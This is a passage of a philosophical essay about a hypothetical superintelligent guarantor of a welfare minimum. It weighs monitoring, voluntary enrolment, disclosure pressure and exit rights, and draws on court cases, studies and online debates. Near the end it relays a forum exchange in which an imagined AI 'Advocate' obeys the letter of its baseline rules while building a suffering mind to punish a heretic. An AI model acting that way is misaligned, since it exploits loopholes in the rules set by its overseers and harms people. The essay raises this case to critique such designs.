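In 2025, the British tax authority, HMRC, matched child benefit claims with Home Office travel records and stopped payments to about 23,500 claimants who seemed to have emigrated. The Guardian and the Northern Irish news site The Detail reported that many had only been on holiday. Some had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, so the records included their departure but not their return. HMRC apologised, reinstated a check of payroll records that it had dropped, and promised to let people respond before it stopped their payments.

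Data matching can also find people who are missing out on help they are entitled to. The Belgian government compares energy suppliers' customer lists with social security records, so most households entitled to a cheaper tariff get it automatically, including many that would probably never have applied.

### What a perfect detector would fix

With a detector that was always right about whether a child or claimant was below the floor, HMRC would not have mistaken a holiday for emigration, and nobody would examine a healthy child for bruises. The detector would also remove bias in judging cases. In Illinois, 52.8% of Black children are the subject of a report before they turn 18, compared with 22.3% of white children. Child Trends attributes such gaps partly to racial bias among staff and the people who make reports, and partly to poverty, including definitions that do not distinguish poverty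 from neglect. Even without bias, Black children would come into contact with the detector more often for as long as a larger share of them were poor. A superintelligence with plenty of resources could also relieve overstretched agencies and help the 44% of confirmed victims for whom they recorded no services.

These benefits are large, and liberal objections that rest mainly on stories of botched investigations are much weaker against a superintelligence than against a human agency. But a perfect detector would not necessarily intervene in fewer families. In 2024, American agencies investigated or assessed about 41 children in every thousand. If the older estimate that 4% of children suffer maltreatment each year still holds, a detector that found exactly those children would identify 40 in every thousand. It would visit almost as many homes as officials do now, but mostly different ones.

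Removing errors usually requires more information. HMRC made its travel data more reliable by looking at people's wages, and school records or a phone's location would have improved it further. A guarantor can therefore bother fewer innocent people by learning more about everybody, but then even the families it leaves alone lose privacy.

Accurate monitoring also can't settle what a state should look for. The gap between Maine and New Jersey comes partly from differences in law and policy, and people would have argued about Scotland's eight indicators however accurately they were measured. A superintelligence could report exactly how much a boy reads and how often his father shouts at him, but someone would still have to decide how much shouting puts the boy below the welfare minimum.

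### What would be left

People fear officials partly because officials make mistakes. A guarantor known never to be wrong would give a good mother less reason to worry about losing her children, but it would give more reason to a mother who drinks too much, and she is one of the people it is most meant to help. Hale and colleagues quoted an earlier European ruling that without medical confidentiality, people may avoid treatment and endanger their own health and, in the case of infectious disease, other people's. Better diagnosis does not reduce that danger, because it comes from what patients expect to happen to their information.

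For *Concealment and Constraint* (2019), the sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Providence, Rhode Island. Most still dealt with doctors, schools and social services, but they hid hardships and details of their home life from staff who might report them, and so missed chances to get help. A superintelligence that saw everything would discover the hardships anyway, so fewer of them would miss out on help. But the mothers could no longer choose whom to tell, and those who still tried to hide things would have to watch what they said to their friends and children.

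Much of the fear comes from what officials can do after they find something. A guarantor that responded to almost every problem with money, childcare or treatment, and removed children only from serious danger, would frighten people less than one that removed them readily. Designers could limit its power this way without improving its ability to detect problems.

The pressure to accept help would be harder to remove. The Supreme Court judges worried that officials would treat a refusal as a sign of risk. Human officials often make this inference lazily, but refusals may be slightly more common in homes where something is wrong. An accurate superintelligence would therefore count a refusal as evidence, and parents would know that it did. They could still say no, but the guarantor would look at them more closely afterwards. A rule could forbid it from using refusals as evidence, but it would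 then miss some children who were at risk.

Families would also lose some independence, even if the guarantor were right about everything. Parents now make many decisions about matters such as bedtimes, religion and how much danger to allow, without having to justify them to anyone. If the Scottish indicators set the minimum, nearly all of these decisions would concern the guarantor. Even a minimum that covered only hunger and violence would require it to see into the home.

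However, a family's independence is mostly the parents' independence. According to CWLA, 76% of the people who maltreated children in 2024 were the children's own parents. A child whose parent beats her has no meaningful privacy or freedom, and may be freer once a stranger starts watching. Barring the guarantor from every home would protect ordinary parents from interference, but it would also leave that child under the abusive parent's control.

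## Guarantees that people choose to join

A guarantor could watch only the people who ask it to. A woman who lives alone and fears a stroke could join, and the man in the unheated hut could stay out. On this view, a guarantee does require monitoring, but no one has to give up privacy or freedom without choosing to.

### Four ways to join

In continuous monitoring by enrolment, a member lets the guarantor constantly observe certain things, such as her heartbeat, her messages or the inside of her home. Simple versions already exist. The Mayo Clinic recorded the heart rhythms, breathing rates and movements of residents of a nearby retirement home, as Peppet described in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). In May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* announced a feature that lets an adult user name someone the company may alert if the user seems at risk of suicide. The chatbot first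 tells the user that an alert is possible, and human reviewers then decide whether to send one. According to Thurrott's *ChatGPT Expands Safety Options With New Trusted Contact Feature for Adults*, the alert gives a general reason and leaves out what the user wrote.

A call button intrudes much less on privacy, because the guarantor learns nothing until the member presses it. But it doesn't help anyone who can't or won't press it.

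A member who gives an advance instruction asks the guarantor to step in later, when they may no longer want it to. The woman who asked it to take her to hospital if she ever stopped eating gave such an instruction, but someone would still have to notice that she had stopped. The guarantor could monitor her meals, or she could leave that to her sister and have the guarantor act only when her sister called.

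With automatic enrolment, everyone starts as a member and may leave. This covers people who would never get round to joining, and babies, who can't. But it also means monitoring people who have never heard of the guarantee, and not returning an opt-out form is poor evidence of consent.

| Design | What the guarantor watches | Who can stop it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring by enrolment | Whatever the member agreed to, all the time | The member, at any time |
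| Call button | Nothing until the member presses it | The member, by not pressing it or by cancelling the call |
| Advance instruction | Only the signs that the member named | The member while she is well, but not during the period she specified |
| Automatic enrolment | The same things as continuous monitoring, for everyone who hasn't left | Anyone who knows about it and opts out, but only from then on |

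### Who is left below the floor

In the invented world, 2% of the 8 billion people would fall below the floor without help, and detection and correction each succeed 99% of the time. Suppose that 60% of people enrol for continuous monitoring, and that they are no more or less likely than others to need help. The share of members left below the floor is

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.99 \times 0.99) \approx 0.04\%.$$

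For the whole population, the coverage formula gives

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.6 \times 0.99 \times 0.99) \approx 0.82\%.$$

About 1.9 million members would remain below the floor, along with 64 million of the people who did not join. A guarantee that at most 0.1% of people would be below the floor would easily hold among members, but the share for all of humanity would be eight times that limit. Families, charities and ordinary governments would presumably still help some of the people who did not join, but without guaranteeing them a minimum.

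The result also depends on who joins. If 80% of the people heading for trouble enrolled, about 35 million people would remain below the floor. If only 40% of them did, 97 million would, even with the same total membership. A scheme that attracts healthy, cautious people and misses desperate ones could have billions of members and still do little about the worst cases.

Under voluntary membership, only members have to put up with false alarms, which is a large advantage over watching everyone. A defender can also say that the 64 million turned down an offer of protection. This is a good answer if they were able to accept and free to refuse.

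### People who cannot join or call

A baby can't enrol, and neither can a woman whose brother has locked her in and taken her phone. Someone with advanced dementia may not understand the offer. An adult who could have joined last month may be unable to when the need arises. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setting up the feature, Trusted Contact, may be hard for someone already in crisis.

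Call buttons have a similar problem. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, England, for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, and 20 of those lay on the floor for an hour or more. The study recorded 143 falls in which the person was alone and couldn't get up, and in 141 of them the person had a call alarm, such as a pendant or a bell in the room.

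| Where the person fell | Falls with an alarm available | Person did not use it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary home | 36 | 28 (78%) |
| Sheltered housing | 39 | 23 (59%) |
| Care home or hospital | 66 | 62 (94%) |
| All | 141 | 113 (80%) |

In 38 of the 141 falls, the person was on the floor for over an hour, and in 37 of those the person had not used the alarm. When people did call for help, it nearly always came within an hour. The main exception was a care-home resident who took more than an hour to crawl round her bed to the bell.

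These figures probably exaggerate how much pressing the button helps, because people who manage to press it tend to be in a better state. Severe cognitive impairment multiplied the odds of a long wait by about eight, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from two to 31. Not calling also mattered less in care homes, where staff usually found the resident within the hour. Still, only one in five people used an alarm, while the earlier calculation assumed four in five. Younger people would no doubt do better, but the buttons are partly meant for the very old.

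Some people had never got into the habit of wearing the pendant. One had taken it off for bed and lay on the floor all night, until someone delivering a newspaper heard shouting through the doorbell intercom. Others chose not to call, one because they wanted to get up without help and another "for fear of being taken into hospital".

Fleming and Brayne suggest developing detectors that detect falls automatically. A guarantor could improve on this by asking aloud whether the person wanted help, and calling an ambulance only if the answer was yes or nobody answered within a minute. Someone who feared hospital could say no, and someone unconscious would still get an ambulance. This seems much better for people who agree to it while they are well than a button they have to press. But it gives up most of the button's privacy, because the guarantor has to monitor them before they fall.

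Somebody else must decide for people who never had the chance to agree. OpenAI's alerts began this way. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company previously offered them only for teenagers' accounts linked to a parent's. That works when the parent is trustworthy, but a violent father is unlikely to enrol his family.

The guarantor could enrol every child automatically and refuse to let parents withdraw them, but it would then be watching nearly every home with a child in it, even if the adults objected. Speaking to each child alone at school every few weeks would intrude far less on privacy, but babies can't answer questions. To stop captors from forcing people to cancel, the guarantor could require a private conversation and a delay of several days before accepting a cancellation. This would help a woman who had joined before her brother locked her in, but not one who hadn't joined.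 A purely voluntary scheme will therefore always miss some of the people with the strongest claim to rescue.

### When joining is the price of aid

A guarantor might also make people choose between being watched and going hungry. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court considered such a choice. Barbara James lived in New York City with her small son, Maurice, and said they had no income except a welfare benefit for families with children. In May 1969 a caseworker wrote that she would visit their home. James offered to supply relevant information and to meet anywhere else, but wouldn't let the caseworker in, so the city stopped her benefit.

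A lower court sided with James, but the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the visit was not a search in the constitutional sense, because if she refused, nobody would enter and the aid would merely stop. He wrote that "the choice is entirely hers" and compared her to a taxpayer who declines to prove a deduction and so has to pay more tax.

Blackmun added that the visit would have been reasonable even if it were a search. Caseworkers had to give notice and come during working hours, and they could not force their way in or snoop. The state also wanted to know how Maurice was, and as a toddler he had no teacher it could ask. This was probably the Court's best argument. According to a footnote, the case file recorded a skull fracture and a possible rat bite. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied in his dissent that the officials had not claimed any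 grounds for suspecting James of abuse or fraud.

Justice William Douglas, who also dissented, asked whether a government may use its money to "buy up" constitutional rights. He doubted that officials would treat a rich farmer this way if the state was paying him not to grow crops. Marshall compared James with a businessman named See who had refused to let a fire inspector into his warehouse. The Court had ruled in favour of See, whose penalty was a suspended fine of $100, while James had lost her only means of supporting herself and her son.

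Marshall's comparison seems right about what makes a choice free. The Court looked at whether anyone would force the door, but James also had to consider what she would live on if she refused. A superintelligence that controlled most of the world's food, energy and medicine could put everybody in her position without using force. Billions of people might then enrol, but their consent would be weak evidence that they had chosen freely.

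The best answer is to give people who refuse monitoring the same money, food and medical treatment as members, so that they lose only the protection that monitoring itself provides. James would have kept her benefit, and a man without a heart monitor would still get an ambulance when a neighbour phoned for one.

That loss can be large, because a man who has a stroke alone and unobserved may die when a member would have lived. But nobody imposed it as a penalty, and adults accept similar risks when they live far from a hospital. Equal benefits therefore solve most of the problem for adults. But the guarantor would keep paying Maurice's mother without ever seeing him, so it would not know whether he was eating.

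### When staying out looks suspicious

Even if the guarantor treats everybody alike, employers, insurers and landlords may not. Peppet, a law professor, argues that disclosure can start as a free choice and become something almost nobody can refuse. Economists call this unraveling, and a standard example is the sale of oranges by the crate. The buyer knows that a crate holds at most 100 oranges but can't open it before paying. Sellers may stay silent about how many oranges are inside, but they face stiff penalties for lying.

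1. A seller with 100 oranges says so, because buyers would otherwise assume there were fewer and pay less.
2. Any seller who stays silent now seems to have 99 at most, so a seller with 99 speaks up too.
3. The same reasoning applies to the seller with 98, and so on down.
4. In the end, silence tells the buyer that the crate is one of the worst.

Insurance works in much the same way. Suppose an insurer has five equal-sized groups of customers, who cost it $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 each a year. It charges customers their actual cost if they share the guarantor's records, and charges everyone else the average cost of those who don't.

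| Groups that stay silent | Price of staying silent | Groups that now save money by sharing |
|---|---:|---|
| All five | $3,000 | $1,000 and $2,000 |
| $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| $4,000 and $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,000 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | None |

Nobody forced the customers to share their records, which they controlled throughout. Peppet concludes that giving people more control over their information, the usual remedy in privacy law, offers little protection here, because that control lets them hand it over.

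A company installing iris scanners across León, Mexico, expected to benefit from this process. Convicted criminals had to register, and the company predicted that everyone else would follow. One of its executives said that "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you". He had scanners to sell, so his remark is weak evidence about what people in León would do.

Unraveling often stops partway. If each customer in the example would pay $600 a year to keep their records private, the $4,000 group would stay silent, because sharing would save them only $500. Peppet also describes a study of which applicants to American colleges, out of about 3,000, voluntarily disclosed their scores on the SAT entrance test. The highest scorers did, but not everyone in the middle did. Women and African Americans were more likely to withhold respectable scores, perhaps because many of them considered the test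 unfair. A shared belief that decent people don't ask for the guarantor's records could also limit unraveling. But a superintelligence could supply verified records at almost no cost, which removes one of the main obstacles to unraveling.

As more households join a voluntary scheme, an innocent family that refuses looks more suspicious. Suppose that 2% of households are hiding something serious, and half of these refuse to join. If 40% of the other households refuse, only about one refusing household in 40 has something to hide. If only 2% of the others refuse, about one in three does. Total enrolment is then about 97%, roughly the coverage that the guarantor needed to keep its promise to the whole world.

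Laws could limit this pressure. Banning questions about membership does little, because people with good records will share them unasked. Banning people from disclosing their membership restricts what they may say about themselves, and Peppet thinks a broad ban of this kind would be unconstitutional in the United States. He prefers rules against using the information, such as the 2008 American law that bars health insurers from using genetic test results. These rules are hard to pass, partly because customers with good results would lose their discounts.

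A more promising idea is that the guarantor could refuse to give anyone proof of membership, including members themselves. An employer could still ask whether someone had joined but couldn't check the answer, much as a secret ballot leaves voters unable to prove how they voted. The idea comes from a proposal that presidents keep encrypted diaries that even they can't open while they are alive, so that a president who failed to produce the diary would reveal nothing by it.

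This would probably stop most unraveling among strangers, although members would lose the chance to use their records to clear their names. It would work less well at home, where a husband might notice a sensor or see a rescuer arrive. The guarantor would also know who had refused, and could treat a refusal as a warning sign.

### What members reveal about other people

A person who never joins can still lose privacy because others do. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) traces this to people's ties to one another, their similarities and their differences. A member's microphone also records her sister when they talk. If members who sleep badly and skip meals are often depressed, the guarantor can guess that a stranger with those habits is too. When nearly everyone's records look alike, an unusual person stands out. Such differences also bring suspicion on people who refuse, according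 to a review of the article on the legal website Jotwell.

Consumer DNA tests can help identify people who never took one. In 2018, the geneticist Yaniv Erlich and colleagues analysed the profiles of 1.28 million people who had taken such tests. They estimated that about 60% of searches for a person of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative, which is often enough to identify the person. A database covering only 2% of a population could provide such a match for almost anyone in that population. Most people have never met all their third cousins, so they can't ask all of them not to take a test.

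A guarantor with 60% of people enrolled would have sources much closer to the people who refused. If people joined independently, someone who refused and shared a home with two other adults would have an 84% chance of living with at least one member. The true figure would be lower, because households tend to decide together. But the person would also have colleagues, friends and a doctor, most of whom would probably be members.

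The guarantor could reduce this loss considerably by using sensors worn on a member's skin instead of microphones in the room, and by deleting anything it picked up about people who hadn't joined. It could also promise never to profile them or act on what it learned. But to delete a visitor's words, it must first recognise whose they are, and by then it has taken them in. On the access account, the loss would be smaller if a simple filter did the sorting instead of the superintelligence.

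Another option is to put sensors in a home only if everyone who lives there agrees. This is fair to flatmates, but it would let a violent husband veto his wife's protection. If she can join without his agreement, the guarantor has to observe him to keep its promise to her, even though he refused. It would also have to observe many harmless husbands without their consent, because it couldn't know beforehand which were dangerous.

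## A guaranteed right to leave

An exit right is a protected ability to leave a community, household or arrangement. If a woman could leave a violent husband at any time and find a safe home and an income elsewhere, the guarantor might not need to watch him at all, because she already knows how he treats her. Defenders of exit rights hope that if leaving were easy enough, people who were badly off would leave, and the guarantor would never have to measure anyone's welfare. It would instead protect their ability to leave and make sure they had somewhere decent to go.

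### From Nozick's utopia to the liberal archipelago

Nozick objected to continuous interference to maintain a fixed distribution, and he ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a utopia built on leaving. He asks readers to imagine any world they like, whose inhabitants can then leave for worlds they have imagined themselves. As Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out, people in this model can leave or create a world without effort or loss. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants can think of another they would rather live in. A king whose subjects can leave this easily has to treat them at least as well as their best alternative would, so they have a kind of welfare floor without anyone having to inspect how they are treated.

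Real people can't create worlds, so Nozick proposed a framework in which they form communities and try out different ways of life. People leave the communities they dislike, or change them, and the bad ones lose their members. He compared this to filtering, which takes less knowledge than designing a perfect society.

Nozick gave a central agency the job of enforcing the right to leave, but he recognised difficulties that he did not settle. Someone who wants to leave may have trained as a doctor at his neighbours' expense after promising to work for them. He may have children, or be fleeing a punishment he deserves. Another difficulty is that, in Nozick's view, someone must make sure children learn about other ways of life, even though their community may not want them to know that a sexually free community exists a hundred miles away.

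The political theorist Chandran Kukathas went further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictured a free society as a group of islands, each of which may run itself as illiberally as it likes as long as it lets unhappy members leave. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, places this view between that of liberals who ask only that minority groups avoid acts such as murder and inciting hatred, and that of liberals such as Will Kymlicka, who want the groups to respect basic liberties and sexual equality among their own members.

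Kukathas also distrusts Nozick's central agency. He argues, according to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, that a state which protects exit has to decide "how easy exit is to be" and will end up reshaping society in its own interests. The reviewer answers that Nozick was describing an ideal state, so the behaviour of real states doesn't refute him. That may be an adequate defence of Nozick, but it doesn't work for a superintelligent guarantor, because somebody would have to build one.

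### A government that hands out tickets

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander worked out what such an agency might do. He imagines a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians settle one island, lesbian separatists another, and people who want to lose weight start a community where nobody may leave open boxes of donuts lying around. Each community has a charter and invites only people who agree with it.

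A central government called UniGov stops the islands from invading one another, polluting one another, or broadcasting to people who don't want to listen. Its most important task is to protect children born into communities they didn't choose. Alexander imagines a Christian couple whose daughter turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. Whenever she wants to leave, she can walk to a UniGov embassy and ask for a free ticket, and the next day an aircraft takes her to an island where she'll be welcome. If anyone stops her from reaching the embassy, threatens her family or puts the slightest pressure on her to stay, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

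Alexander admits that this isn't nearly enough, because an abused child may be too young to know she can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray her parents. So UniGov also enforces "pretty strict laws on child-rearing". Every child must take a class from a UniGov representative, who gives a basic picture of the world, describes the other communities and explains where to ask for a ticket. The representative also tells children about the capital, a neutral place that admits anybody, and reminds them that people with enough supporters can have a ship of their own.

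The embassies require almost no monitoring, but the child-rearing laws require a lot, because UniGov can't tell whether parents obey them without finding out what happens at home. About 2.4 billion people are under 18, so UniGov would have to inspect a large share of the world's households, and it would face the difficulties states have already had in monitoring children. The class is less intrusive, but UniGov still needs a list of every child and regular access to each of them, and a teacher who notices a bruise will presumably act on it. Even the ban on pressure is hard to enforce from outside, since a father can threaten his daughter without anyone else hearing.

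A critic posting on the forum LessWrong as EverythingWrongWithSSC asked who would teach the class, who would write the curriculum and who would control the army. The critic also expected people to stay on islands that oppressed them because those islands produced goods they needed. Commenters replied that Alexander had offered a model for judging whether a change moves the world in a good direction, and that no model fits reality completely. That reply is fair, because Alexander wrote that the archipelago was not a practical solution. But anyone who wants a superintelligence to run something like UniGov needs answers to the critic's questions.

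The blogger unifixion offers a defence in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, arguing that a global institution can be both powerful and safe if it does only one thing. UniGov would protect exit as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the IAEA does its narrow job by sending inspectors to nuclear sites, and the equivalent sites for checking that people are free to leave are their homes. By the end of Alexander's own post, UniGov's mandate had also grown well beyond exit to include pollution, broadcasting and higher taxes on people who leave a community after benefiting from its schools.

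### What it takes to be able to leave

The political theorist William Galston listed four conditions for a meaningful right to exit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* summarises. People must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be fit to take part in another way of life. Someone also has to let them out of the door. For a guarantor, the requirements can be arranged by what it would have to check:

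| What leaving requires | What the guarantor has to check | What it has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing of alternatives | Everyone has heard about other places from somebody their community doesn't control | Who has attended a class or a private talk |
| Being able to want to go, and to ask | Fear, drugs or upbringing haven't made the wish impossible | Family life and state of mind |
| Safe passage | Nobody blocks or punishes people who leave, or their relatives | Roads and embassies, and threats made in private |
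| Somewhere acceptable to arrive | A place will admit them, and life there is above the floor | Conditions in that place |

Meeting the information requirement intrudes little on privacy or liberty, since a short talk once a year would cover most of it. Guaranteeing safe passage also intrudes little if it only means keeping the roads safe, but it intrudes far more if it includes protecting people from whispered threats.

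An acceptable destination is hard to provide because other people are free to refuse newcomers. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes how white residents could each refuse to associate with a black family, and then shun any white neighbour who did associate with them. Each resident would be using an ordinary freedom, but together they would exclude the family. Alexander's capital solves this by admitting everyone. The guarantor would have to monitor welfare there, but even if all 160 million people heading for trouble in the invented world moved in, it would be watching only 2% of humanity instead of 97%. It could also inspect the buildings and food supplies without monitoring residents' private lives.

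Nearly all of the remaining intrusion comes from checking whether people are able to want to go.

### Okin's argument and Kukathas's answer

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. In many patriarchal communities, girls get less schooling than their brothers, marry young and grow up believing that a good woman obeys. By the time one of them has reason to leave, she may have small children, no money, no qualifications and no experience of deciding anything for herself. Her brother, who has less to escape from, could leave much more easily. Okin also thought this weakens women inside the group, because nobody needs to make concessions to someone who can't credibly threaten to leave.

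Okin therefore wanted women to have more say within their communities as well as a way out. A devout Catholic woman who objects to her Church's treatment of women may not want to stop being a Catholic, because she would lose most of what she was trying to protect.

Kukathas holds that a person is free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains her, however hard leaving would be for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, a desperately poor wife remains free to go even if her husband torments her and she is terrified of the outside world. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share his wish to protect freedom of conscience but reply that a right not to be coerced is not enough unless people also have the capabilities they need to use it.

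Kukathas has better arguments than his definition of freedom. Norton (2021) recounts one of his examples in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, about a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan who knows little of the world beyond his district. The man is comfortable, has family and friends, takes pride in his skill and finds meaning in his religion. Kukathas suggests that he may have an interest in not having his beliefs challenged. A guarantor that insisted on teaching him to question everything, so that his decision to stay would count, might leave him worse off.

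*Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) also quotes an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman who campaigned for girls' education. She wrote that she could break the old traditions if it weren't for a stronger bond, "the love I have for those who gave me life". No government could have removed that bond, and few people would want one to try.

Both seem right about different people. The fisherman's community hasn't set out to trap him, and his life is above almost any reasonable minimum. Okin's argument is about women whose upbringing has prepared them for lives that may fall below it. But the fisherman and an abused wife may both sincerely say they don't want to leave. To tell them apart, the guarantor has to know how each lives, which the right to leave was supposed to make unnecessary.

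### How the chance to leave protects people who stay

Alexander himself doubts whether people would use an exit right. Americans can move to Canada or to another state fairly easily, but hardly any do so for political reasons. Most people have homes, friends and jobs they don't want to abandon.

But an exit right can help people who never use it. Suppose that a wife's life is worth $v$ to her in her marriage and would be worth $e$ if she left, and that leaving costs her $c$ in money, danger and grief. She does better by going whenever $e - c > v$. A husband who wants to keep her therefore has to make sure that

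$$v \ge e - c.$$

A numerical example illustrates Okin's point. Suppose a peaceful marriage is worth 10 to a woman, a violent one 4 and life on her own 7, and that leaving takes away 1. If the law requires her husband's consent to a divorce, she can't credibly threaten to leave, and he can keep her at 4. If she can leave without his consent, she would get 6, so he must stop hitting her or lose her. But if leaving takes away 4, because she would lose her home and her friends, she would end up with only 3, less than if she stayed, and the new law does nothing for her.

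The inequality is very attractive to a guarantor because it shows two ways to improve life inside marriages without observing them. The guarantor can raise $e$ by providing good homes for people who leave, and lower $c$ by paying for the move.

The best evidence that this happens comes from American divorce law. From the late 1960s, most states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement. Because they did so in different years, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers could compare changes in the states that had reformed with changes over the same period in states that hadn't (*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, 2006). After the reforms, suicide among women fell by 8% to 16%, with no clear change among men. Domestic violence fell by about 30%, and the number of women murdered by their partners fell by about 10%.

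Some of these women were safer because they had divorced. But Wolfers found in separate work that the reforms raised the divorce rate only modestly and for about a decade, which seems too little to explain a 30% fall in violence. Husbands who knew their wives could leave probably behaved better.

Other research makes the size of the effect uncertain. The violence figure depends on two national surveys, in 1976 and 1985, and many states had already changed their laws before the first. On murder, Thomas Dee found in 2003 that the reforms made no detectable difference to the number of wives killed by husbands, while more wives killed their husbands. Andrew Goodman-Bacon reanalysed the suicide data in 2021 to illustrate a flaw in the usual method, which can understate a benefit that grows over time because it compares states that reform later with states that reformed early. He also found that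 the estimate changes a lot with technical choices, such as whether to give populous states more weight. In Mexico, Aixa García-Ramos (2021) found that partner violence rose after similar reforms.

All of this is decent evidence that a right to leave can protect people who stay, but not that it always will. The inequality assumes that the husband wants his wife to stay, believes that she can go and can control himself. Some men respond to the threat of losing a wife by attacking her. A community has even less reason to bargain with one unhappy member out of ten thousand, and might be glad to see her leave. It would have to take notice if hundreds were ready to go, as Alexander's factory owners do when their workers start moving to a better factory.

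### One private question a month

In a simple design, every person would enter a booth alone once a month and answer the question "Do you want to leave?" Anyone who presses "yes" goes to the capital, or to another place that will take them, without returning home first. Anyone who presses "no" goes home, and nobody else can find out what they pressed. A basic machine could record the answer, so that the superintelligence can't infer anything from a trembling voice.

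Each month, the guarantor learns one word about each person and whether they turned up. It never has to decide who is below the welfare minimum. A false alarm does little harm, because someone who leaves a good home has chosen to and can go back. The scheme restricts liberty by making the appointment compulsory, which at five minutes a month takes an hour a year.

Attendance may be the most useful part, because the brother who has locked up his sister must either bring her to the booth or have the guarantor come looking for her. She needn't have joined anything beforehand, but she would wait about two weeks on average for her next appointment, which is much too long for someone whose life is in immediate danger.

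How well the question works depends on how often people in trouble say yes. If a beaten wife has a 10% chance of pressing the button each month, because on most days she is frightened or hopes that he will change, the chance that she has left within a year is

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%.$$

If her monthly chance is 1%, it is 11%. If her upbringing has made leaving unthinkable, it's zero however many times the machine asks.

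Leaving also solves only some problems. Suppose that half of the 160 million shortfalls in the invented world come from a person's surroundings, such as a violent home or a hungry village. If 72% of these people leave within a year, about 103 million people remain below the floor. Even if all of them left at once, the other 80 million would remain, which is 1% of humanity and ten times what the guarantor promised. A woman with severe depression would still have it after she left, and a man who has had a stroke can't get to the booth, though the guarantor would eventually notice his absence. The question therefore suits a promise of protection far better than a promise of wellbeing.

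Captors would adapt to it too. A husband might let his wife go to the booth each month but keep their baby at home, or threaten to hurt her mother if she doesn't come back. The guarantor could let her ask to take her child with her, and collect the child before the husband knew. It would then have to decide custody in a few minutes on one parent's word, or examine the family first.

The wording of the question also matters. Kartini would probably have pressed "no" because she didn't want to leave her parents, but she might have pressed "yes" if the machine had asked whether she wanted to live differently. The guarantor could add that question and publish the totals for each large community, which would show its leaders how many members were unhappy without identifying any of them. This would give people some of the say Okin wanted them to have. In a household of three, though, publishing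 the total would nearly identify the unhappy person.

### A separate utopia for everyone

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) takes separation almost as far as possible. Each person would receive a utopia of their own instead of moving between communities, and people who wanted to live together could pool their resources. Each person would also have an AI, called an Advocate, to represent what they would want after more thought, much as Yudkowsky had proposed for humanity as a whole. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, including "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and a ban on using a utopia as a weapon. Roko argues that most conflict happens between people who live near each other, so separating them would greatly reduce the need for police.

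Thomas Cederborg objected in the comments that the rules would not protect people from the Advocates, even if everyone obeyed them perfectly. Cederborg imagines a man, Bob, who wishes nobody harm but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics, such as Steve. Bob's Advocate may not touch Steve, and it may create a new mind only if that mind would enthusiastically consent to existing. So it designs OldSteve, a version of what Steve might have become, who thinks he has a moral duty to exist and who suffers terribly because of how his own mind works. Steve would be horrified, because he regards OldSteve as himself, but the Advocate has broken no rule, since nobody tortures OldSteve and he has consented to existing.

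Roko first answered that the AIs enforcing the rules could be as powerful as the Advocates. But better enforcement doesn't help when the rules allow the conduct. Roko then suggested blocking Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg replied that this would mean erasing memories of every conversation about Steve, and that a clever AI would probably find him anyway from the traces he had left on other people's lives.

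Roko also suggested letting anyone stop an activity in another utopia by giving up as many resources as the activity used, after which both sets of resources would be destroyed. Cederborg pointed out that ten people with modest needs could use this to kill nine others. If everyone starts with an equal share and each of the ten gives up nine-tenths of theirs, together they can destroy everything that keeps the nine alive and still live comfortably on what remains.

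For OldSteve himself, Roko suggested Alexander's compulsory class, where somebody would explain how the system worked and offer him a way out. Cederborg answered that OldSteve already has all the information he needs, and would listen politely to the teacher and decline. Roko accepted that no sharp line separates people who unwisely consent to suffering from people who really want the life they have.

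Cederborg's own suggestion is to give each person influence over which wishes about them an AI may adopt. Steve could then prevent Bob's Advocate from ever wanting to punish him. This seems a better defence than a longer list of rules, but it protects only people who exist when the AI forms its wishes, which excludes OldSteve.

### People whom leaving cannot protect

People who couldn't enrol or press a call button, such as babies and people with advanced dementia, can't leave by themselves either, so the guarantor still has to find them and judge how they are. Their carers are also partly stuck, since a son who looks after his father may reasonably feel that he can't leave even if he is free to.

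Some people might sign the right away. Nozick believed that a free system would let a man sell himself into slavery, and he accepted that people could contract out of his voluntary framework. If everybody did so, he wrote, the framework would not operate again until the next generation came of age. A guarantor could refuse to enforce such contracts and keep asking the slave its monthly question. That would override an agreement he had freely made, but he would lose at most the power to bind his future self, which seems a small loss compared with always having a way out.

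Minds that someone has made unable to want to leave are a harder case. A strict upbringing occasionally fails, and a few people leave even the most closed communities, but a designer of digital minds, which run on computers, might rule this out. Each of these minds would answer "no" every month, sincerely and without fear, and a mind that was simply content would give the same answer. The fisherman's "no" deserves respect partly because nobody shaped him to give it. To learn whether the same is true of OldSteve, somebody would have to examine how his mind works and why Bob's Advocate built it that way, and Bob would have to give them access.

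## Resources for everyone without checks on anyone

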